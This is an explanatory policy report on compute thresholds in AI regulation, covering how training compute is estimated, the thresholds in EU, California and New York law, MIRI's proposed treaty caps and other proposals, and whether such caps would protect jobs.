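# Compute thresholds for halting AI progress or for stopping only dangerous AI systems

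## What a compute threshold counts and how existing rules use it

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into law, and some researchers have proposed far stricter ones to halt AI development. Thresholds measured in the same unit can have either of two aims. A freeze would stop any model from becoming more capable than existing ones, while a danger-only limit would stop only the models that someone judges unacceptably dangerous and leave room for other gains.

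### Training compute

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a developer feeds the network data, mostly text cut into short pieces called tokens, and software adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token a little better. Each step of arithmetic in this process, such as one addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's rating in FLOP per second would then correspond to the car's speed.

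For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The network needs about two to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which developers can use to find out whether EU law covers them, include the formula.

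DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released it in December 2024, published both inputs: 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, the "active" ones, on any given token. Using the total in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high and would put the model above the EU's legal threshold. The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

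A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed the developer achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Outsiders could use this method without examining the model, since they could work from a cloud provider's records of chip use.

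The costs in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates. They are scaled up or down from an estimate by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to superintelligence, that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. The compute figures for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 come from putting their published parameter and token counts into the formula.

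| Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost | What lies near it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | $10,000 | Early GPT-3 versions began to do arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 |
| 10^23 | $100,000 | Many models with one to three billion parameters; OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^24 | $1 million | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10^24; DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $10 million | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), about 3.8 × 10^25 |
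| 10^26 | $100 million | Runs on the order of 100,000 chips, by the largest developers |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | Ten times the highest threshold now in law |

The rows for 10^26 and 10^27 name no models because the developers who work at that scale rarely publish the numbers the formula needs.

### Why regulators count compute

Compute thresholds address a concern about what AI models can do. Regulating capabilities directly is difficult because, as MIRI points out, a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then it might be too late to contain a dangerous one. But a developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips for it, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take before the run begins.

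*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several further advantages of measuring compute. Training any model requires compute, and the amount used is a number that outsiders can verify afterwards. Compute also rises with spending, so a regulator can use it to reach the few companies that can afford enormous runs while leaving universities and small firms alone. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that companies training models at 10^26 FLOP have training budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

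The link from compute to capability is looser. As training compute grows, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its practical abilities improve less evenly. In the GPT-3 experiments, smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than sudden changes in the model. Even if they are right, regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a set of instructions works. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable over time.

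For these reasons, even supporters of compute thresholds usually want to use them to pick out models for closer inspection. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the AI companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also accepts compute as an initial filter at best, because it can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones.

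### Reporting triggers and training caps

A compute threshold in law can be either a reporting trigger or a training cap. Every threshold now in force is a reporting trigger, so a developer who crosses it must report, test or take precautions but may still train. A training cap makes training above the threshold illegal, and MIRI's proposed treaty would set one at 10^24 FLOP.

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest threshold aimed at the most advanced models, at 10^25 FLOP. The Act legally presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because the Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before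 the main training run starts, this notice can come before any training.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards do not qualify a model for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A separate and much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether something is a general-purpose model. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

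Developers have owed these duties since August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict, recall or withdraw them from the market, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are serious, but they apply to selling and supplying a model, and none of them lets the Commission forbid a training run because of its size.

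Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, though observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission could change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Changing a cap would meet similar hesitation, and the stakes for each company would be far higher.

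California set its threshold ten times higher. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and disclose critical safety incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the text of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

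New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26. The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers ahead of the law's start on 1 January 2027, and that California's law had been in force since January 2026. New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. As in California, developers that meet these requirements may train models of any size.

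President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first government measure with a compute threshold. It attached requirements to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, while the order was still in force, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so a fall in computing prices would not by itself have brought cheaper models under the bill.

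### What experts think compute thresholds are for

The best evidence on expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. They invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The statement that some thresholds should use training compute averaged only 0.28 and divided respondents more than any other in the survey. The equivalent statements for thresholds based on capabilities, estimated risk and "red lines" (abilities no model should have) all averaged above 1. Respondents were more favourable to limited uses of compute. They leaned towards using it to identify systems that need further scrutiny (0.68) and towards requiring extra risk assessments from developers who cross a compute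 threshold (0.97). Of the statements about compute, they agreed most strongly that it should not determine on its own whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20).

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of using compute to select systems for scrutiny, averaging −0.17 compared with 0.79 for everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of those who gave their sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction is unsurprising because the scrutiny would fall on industry.

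This counts against a danger-only training cap based on compute alone, because such a cap uses compute in almost exactly the way respondents said it should not be used. It matters less for a freeze, whose supporters need not claim that every model above the threshold is dangerous. None of the 98 statements proposed a ban on training above some amount of compute. Schuett and colleagues also note that the survey never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have nudged respondents towards accepting them.

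### What to count

A model's training compute depends on which computation is counted, though the formula makes it look fixed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for what to include. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text.

The EU's rule is broader. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for evaluations does not count, nor does compute for exploratory experiments that only taught the staff something. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

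Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent", opens a wider gap in what the threshold covers. Under the EU guidelines, the parent's training compute does not count towards the small model's total. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent and 3 × 10^24 on a model distilled from it. The distilled model is well below the EU's threshold, although much of its ability came from a training run well above it.

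Models are also trained after pretraining, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software reinforces the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 this way on top of V3. MIRI puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 3.3 × 10^24 for V3, so the later training added perhaps a fifth, though both numbers are approximate. SB 53 adds such training to the original total, and so does the EU when the same developer does it. SB 1047 would instead have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model once the fine-tuning itself reached 3 × 10^25 operations.

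A mistake on any of these points means a late notice or a missing document under a reporting trigger, but under a training cap it determines whether a more capable model is allowed to exist. For example, if a cap didn't count the compute used to train a parent model, a company with a large model from before the ban could keep distilling it into new models that are each under the limit.

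## Deciding whether to stop all gains or only dangerous systems

A cap on training compute can be meant to stop all gains in AI capabilities or only to prevent dangerous systems, and the number alone does not show which. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team explains why its draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The team writes that one option is to set the limit so low that nobody ever trains a model more capable than those from before the agreement, which someone worried about job losses might want. The team instead aims to prevent anyone from training superintelligence or other unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes that this danger begins somewhere above the best existing models but doesn't know how far above, so it recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution.

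MIRI aims to stop only dangerous systems, but its compute threshold would come close to freezing AI progress. The aim and the threshold are consistent now, but would no longer be once anyone learned more about where danger begins.

Stated exactly, a freeze succeeds if no new model exceeds the best existing one. A danger-only limit succeeds if nobody trains an unacceptably dangerous model, however much other models improve. (Slowing progress without stopping it is another aim again, and it suits other kinds of limit.)

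A treaty would have to specify what "exceeds" means in the definition of a freeze and what "unacceptably" means in the definition of a danger-only limit. "Exceeds" is ambiguous because a new model might be better than the best existing one at programming but worse at chemistry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's full draft, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could apply this definition to a model before training it, so the draft uses compute as a stand-in.

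### Where danger begins

Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that training methods stay the same, so more compute means a more capable model. Stopping all gains then requires a cap of 10^26 FLOP, regardless of how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. The right cap for stopping only dangerous systems depends on that amount.

If danger begins well above the frontier, say at 10^29 FLOP, a danger-only cap could be set at 10^28, which leaves a tenfold margin for error and still allows runs a hundred times larger than any so far. At the rough price given earlier, a run of that size would cost about ten billion dollars. Few developers could afford one, so a government that wants to stop only dangerous systems might need no more than reporting triggers for a while. A freeze would give up everything that models trained with between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP could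 do. MIRI warns that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", and it describes the main goal of its threshold as letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk.

If danger begins at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the frontier, the two aims lead to about the same cap. A danger-only limit could in theory be slightly higher than a freeze, but that margin would soon disappear as methods improved. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP could produce a dangerous model in about eight months. Errors in counting compute would also take up part of the margin. A cautious regulator would therefore set a danger-only cap at or below the frontier from the start. The choice of aim would still affect what could justify raising the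 cap later.

If systems become dangerous at or below the frontier, for example at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a limit on only dangerous systems is stricter than a freeze on all gains. A freeze would meet its goal while still letting anyone train new models as capable as the best existing one, all of which would be dangerous. A danger-only cap in this example would have to be below 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would ban new models that are weaker than some already in use.

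Even that would not be enough, because at least one dangerous model would already exist. Scher and colleagues write that governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than those in their training-focused draft. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also concludes that limits on training become less relevant once dangerous systems exist.

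MIRI's cap would therefore work best if AI becomes dangerous above the current frontier. If that point is far above the frontier, the cap also blocks harmless gains. If it is just above, stopping all gains and stopping only dangerous systems would call for about the same cap, and MIRI's is around that level or lower. The cap would do much less if existing models are already dangerous, because the draft leaves them in use.

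Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgement will not stay valid indefinitely. The draft exempts models that exist when the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would happen one to two years later. Models finished in the meantime would also be exempt, so governments would have to assess those newer models before signing.

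### MIRI's proposed agreement

The draft describes a coalition of countries led by the United States and China. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run it from day to day. The draft has three compute thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, member countries ban all training runs.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, they ban post-training. This includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement.
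- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must report a run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring.

Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could train without oversight. MIRI chose this figure partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the report to the technical body would include all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and that list could exclude methods invented after the agreement began. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause the run.

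These figures fit the draft's hardware rules, which would require countries to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold, but training a model above the ban's threshold would be impractical.

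People could keep using older models, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues estimated that there were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Developers had openly released the parameters of many of them, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them. Governments could still prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the post-training limit. The figures given earlier for DeepSeek suggest that turning V3 into R1 took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about seven times what the draft would allow.

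The draft also restricts research, to keep better methods from undermining the cap. The restrictions cover new training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many sites to avoid monitoring, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which researchers could do under supervision, and "prohibited" work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal, and the draft encourages it.

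The research rules are probably the hardest part of the agreement to accept, and Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The need for these rules depends partly on the aim and on where danger begins. If danger began far above the frontier, a regime that stopped only dangerous systems could allow much of this research for a time and lower its compute cap as methods improved. Because danger may be close, MIRI thinks waiting to restrict research is too risky.

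### What else depends on the aim

The aim also determines which exemptions make sense. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, although the United States or China could veto an exemption. Some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

A supporter of a danger-only limit can easily defend these exemptions, because even an excellent model for reading X-rays brings nobody much closer to superintelligence. The main risk is that a developer could use a medical or driving project as cover for training a general-purpose model, which supervision is meant to catch.

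Which exemptions a freeze should allow depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to protect jobs, exempting self-driving vehicles would allow a technology designed to do the work of drivers. A medical exemption might cover software that helps doctors but not software that replaces them.

Safety tests could also conflict with a freeze on all capability gains. An evaluator may need to train a model further to find out what it could do if misused, and the resulting model might be more capable than any before it. Supporters of a freeze might accept the test if the evaluator deleted the model afterwards.

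A freeze on all gains measures progress against existing models, so it can allow those models as long as nobody improves them. MIRI's draft does not fully prevent improvement, because a developer could add up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training to the best model in the world, and the result might well be better than any earlier model. MIRI can accept a small gain of this kind if the model stays safe, but a strict freeze would need a lower post-training limit or a complete ban. Any limit would also have to cover the total from successive rounds of training on the same model, because the draft's limit applies to a single run.

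Regulators would also need different evidence for each aim. To maintain a freeze, they would compare new models with the best old one and lower the cap if the new models began to catch up, even if none of them was dangerous. To adjust a danger-only cap, they would study dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Convincing proof that models trained with 10^26 FLOP were safe would be a good reason to raise a danger-only cap, but not one meant to maintain a freeze.

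MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that the technical body could test new models to update the thresholds. Given MIRI's aim, those tests should measure dangerous abilities in particular, because a general score would show that models were improving without showing whether they were becoming more dangerous.

The two aims also differ in what counts as failure. A cap meant to stop only dangerous systems could fail even if everyone obeyed it, if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows. MIRI calls its 10^24 FLOP threshold a gamble that this much compute is not enough to train superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement.

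Conversely, someone could break the cap and produce a harmless model. If that model beat the best existing one, a freeze on all gains would have failed, but a limit meant to stop only dangerous systems would not have. The draft would still treat the violation as grave. It presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. Without this presumption, every violator could argue that their model was safe, and inspectors would have to judge that claim after the model existed.

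### Other proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them specify compute thresholds, of which MIRI's is the lowest. All four proposals aim to stop only dangerous systems.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt only training above a threshold, to prevent "uncontrollably powerful AI". Koopmanschap and Barten later list the proposal as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, but the original text is less definite. It describes 10^25 as a figure often cited in regulatory proposals and as an initial ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when crossed. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the later reading may reflect what the team meant, but treating 10^25 as a carefully argued cap would be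 a mistake.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' method for updating the threshold fits a freeze better than their stated aim. An expert panel would revise the threshold when a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed. This would hold general ability roughly constant. They prefer broad tests because tests for specific dangers can miss dangers nobody has thought of, and they would add a large safety margin because the broad tests are imprecise. This choice is reasonable, but it gives the panel no way to learn whether the threshold is too high or too low for safety.

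*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Researchers would use the time to develop a science of intelligence and methods for keeping very powerful AI under human control. Koopmanschap and Barten give the plan's cap as 10^27 FLOP, with licences required from 10^25. According to Barnett and colleagues, the plan would also ban particular dangerous abilities, such as self-improvement, and require developers to justify the safety of their systems. These extra rules make sense in a plan under which models are expected to keep improving below the cap.

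Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, also proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes what governments must prohibit, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, from what they must manage. Aguirre doubts that the cap could do much more than prevent such a runaway, because a compute limit is unlikely to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. Aguirre therefore adds strict legal liability and a licensing system for AI that combines high autonomy, broad scope and expert-level ability.

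Under the plan in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, developers would have to register any training run above 10^25 FLOP, but whether they needed advance approval would depend on what the system could do. A system strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence, such as a self-driving car or the protein-structure model AlphaFold, would need no permission for training. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would first have to approve the developer's safety plan. The plan explicitly allows more capable models below its compute cap. An international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety.

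Aguirre also counts compute more strictly than the EU does. A distilled model's total would include the compute used to train its parent, which closes the gap described earlier. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, developers could still distil any parent trained with comfortably less compute than the cap. Under MIRI's cap, the same accounting would prevent them from distilling any existing frontier model.

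| Proposal | What it is meant to prevent | Ban on training above | Duties below the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Superintelligence, until developers can build it safely | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Uncontrollably powerful AI | 10^25 FLOP, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | No separate threshold |
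| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for twenty years | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^25 |
| Keep the Future Human | Runaway superintelligence | 10^27 FLOP | Registration from 10^25; approval depends on abilities |

The highest cap in the table is a thousand times the lowest, although the proposals have similar aims. Part of the difference comes from what else each proposal relies on. Aguirre relies on liability and licensing to handle dangerous systems below the cap, while MIRI wants to stop training before models can automate AI research, and doubts that regulators would know how to make more advanced systems safe. The rest comes from how much danger each proposal would allow in exchange for further progress. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is adequate by itself only if danger begins above that level. If danger begins just above a frontier of 10^26 FLOP, developers could legally train a dangerous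 model unless the licensing system stopped them.

None of the four aims to stop all gains for its own sake. Barnett and colleagues say the main goal of a halt is to stop AI capabilities from advancing anywhere in the world, but they want this to prevent loss of control, misuse, war and extreme concentrations of power. They also want governments to be able to reverse the halt once safety is assured. Someone who wanted a lasting freeze could use MIRI's thresholds, but would have to rewrite the exemptions, the post-training rule and the conditions for ending the ban.

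## Reasons for stopping all gains, including jobs

The proposed caps described so far are all meant to prevent danger, so stopping harmless progress as well requires a different reason. MIRI mentions one, job loss, because even marginal improvements to current AI could have a big effect on employment. Someone worried about jobs might oppose training the next model even if they agreed it would be safe.

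### Why a small improvement could matter

Much office work consists of long chains of steps in which one mistake can spoil the result. If an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes E steps without a mistake with probability p^E. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, calculates that over 100 steps, a system with 95% accuracy per step succeeds 0.6% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy succeeds 36.6% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the same formula gives about 90%.

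More reliable systems also need less supervision. If a firm wants a 90% chance that each stretch of work between human checks contains no mistakes, then by the paper's formula an employee would have to check every 10 steps at 99% reliability but only every 105 steps at 99.9%, and so could oversee about ten times as much work. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they rarely are. The 99.9% system may also be hard to build, because each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering effort as the one before. But the two systems would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

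Firms may also respond suddenly to small improvements in AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents an economic model in which a firm fits better AI into its existing way of working until a further small gain makes it worthwhile to reorganise the work altogether. An insurer, for example, might use AI to read claims and draft letters, while a clerk makes the decision in between. Once the AI decides reliably enough, the insurer can give it all three steps. A regulator watching test scores would have trouble predicting which gain would trigger the reorganisation.

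Better AI can also create work, by lowering prices or making employees more productive. It is least likely to do so when it automates tasks that are only just worth automating. If software does a job for $19 that a worker did for $20, the firm saves $1 and the worker loses $20. In a study of how the US tax system treats automation, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo find that automating such tasks adds little to productivity while pushing employment below the level that would be best for society.

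### What has happened to employment

The most detailed evidence comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six US workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then compares how employment in them has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026.

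They find no widespread displacement across the economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, since departures have changed less. Base pay has barely changed.

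Employment of young workers fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also depend more than before on the choice of statistical method. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's effect.

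Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) tracked the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. Large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, as the researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Instead, they found the mix broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. It was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that had started before AI spread through workplaces. Later updates found much the same. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, and Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* says the data run through March 2026.

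The two sets of findings are compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so employers could hire many fewer of them into exposed occupations without changing the national mix much. Other research from 2026 is also mixed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis used US data up to 2024 and found that sectors more exposed to AI gained employment. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries just after ChatGPT appeared, though some of those trends may have begun earlier.

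This evidence supports a worry about entry-level hiring more than one about mass unemployment. It does not show how much of the effect on jobs came from better models and how much from wider adoption, because both happened between 2022 and 2026 and payroll records cannot easily separate them. That is the most important question for a freeze, since a training cap would stop only the improvement in models.

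Governments that wait for clearer evidence of AI's effects on jobs may act too late. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that measurable effects may appear only after firms formally adopt the technology. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that AI's effects on work will look normal before they look existential. If Leicht is right, stable employment figures today are weak evidence of how a much more capable model would affect jobs.

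### Would a training cap protect jobs?

Suppose, with invented figures, that existing models can do 30% of the tasks in an economy and firms use them for 10%. Even after a perfect freeze on capabilities, firms would still automate another 20 percentage points of tasks. If models would otherwise have improved until they could do 50% of tasks, the freeze would prevent half of the automation that would have followed without it.

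A freeze might also take years to make any difference. If firms can adopt AI for another 4% of tasks each year, they will need five years to get from 10% to 30%, with or without a freeze. They would not run out of tasks that the old models can do until the sixth year. Better models might have sped up adoption by being easier to install, in which case the freeze would have some effect sooner.

In practice the 30% would not stay fixed. Companies would build existing models into more products, and competition would make them cheaper to run, so tasks once too expensive to automate would become worth automating. Even MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models in use, and developers can get better results from an old model in several ways without a large training run.

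A cap would therefore most help people whose work current models cannot do at all. It would do less for a graduate applying for the kind of job in which young people's employment has already fallen. It might still help that graduate if employers are hiring less because they expect AI to improve. Revelio Labs points out that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy AI, and that workers may also choose different skills in anticipation. A law firm that had stopped recruiting juniors because it expected better models might start again if it believed a freeze would last. Nobody has shown how much hiring depends on such expectations.

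### The economics of slowing automation

Economists have studied a closely related question: whether governments should slow automation while workers adjust. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy as a set of "islands", each standing for a type of job or part of an industry. In the model, when a new technology can do the work on some islands, wages there fall to match the technology's cost, and workers leave gradually as they find other jobs or learn new skills.

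Workers leave the affected jobs slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7% of Americans in routine jobs moved out each year, so roughly three quarters would still be there after a decade. Incomes in those jobs fell 12% between 1985 and 2000, and in the model they recover by 2025. A temporary tax on the technology helps workers because it raises the price they have to compete with. In the model, a 10% tax makes the wages of workers still in the affected jobs 10% higher than they would be without it.

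The best tax on routine automation would have been 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995. It would then have declined, reaching 1% by 2020 in the scenario where it fell fastest. Affected workers lost the equivalent of 1–3% of their welfare without the tax, but would have gained up to 1% with it.

Lehr and Restrepo treat slower AI progress as a separate question and reach a different answer, even though that result seems to support it. An invented example shows why. Suppose a worker charges $100 for each of three tasks, and software can do them for $50, $80 and $98.

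| Software's cost | With a 5% tax | Loss to society from the tax | If slower progress makes the software 5% costlier | Loss to society from slower progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $52.50, firm uses software | None; government collects $2.50 | $52.50, firm uses software | $2.50 |
| $80 | $84, firm uses software | None; government collects $4 | $84, firm uses software | $4 |
| $98 | $102.90, firm keeps the worker | $2 | $102.90, firm keeps the worker | $2 |

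Under either the tax or slower progress, the firm faces the same prices and the worker keeps the same task. The tax costs society $2 and raises $6.50 that the government can give to displaced workers, while slower progress costs society $8.50 and raises no revenue.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, faster progress always increases welfare once the best taxes are in place, but without those taxes, slower progress can help or hurt. They estimated no gain from slower progress in either case they measured, the automation of routine jobs and competition from Chinese imports. A training cap slows progress and leaves the use of existing technology untaxed, so this result counts against a cap as a way of protecting workers.

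*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) gives another reason to slow automation. Displaced workers expect their incomes to recover eventually, but they can't borrow enough to get by until then. Firms ignore this when deciding how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly. A tax that slows automation can be worthwhile even for a government that does not care about equality.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the US economy, the best policy is a tax that slows automation, raising its half-life (the time it takes to get halfway) from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80% increase in consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. Their 2022 draft put it at 4%, a figure that still circulates, but the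 published version replaced it.

Both studies support slowing the use of automation modestly and temporarily. Neither recommends stopping it, because slowing it helps by giving people time to move to other work, and that benefit ends once they have moved.

The studies also assume there will be better work to move to. In *Optimal Gradualism*, everyone's real wages are higher in the long run. Someone who expects AI to become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything would reject that assumption and conclude that a temporary tax would only postpone the problem. Lehr and Restrepo also find that an untaxed economy is more likely to benefit from faster progress when workers move to new jobs quickly and the technology improves slowly at first. AI might improve quickly from the start, so their finding that slower progress would have brought no gain in earlier episodes may not apply to it.

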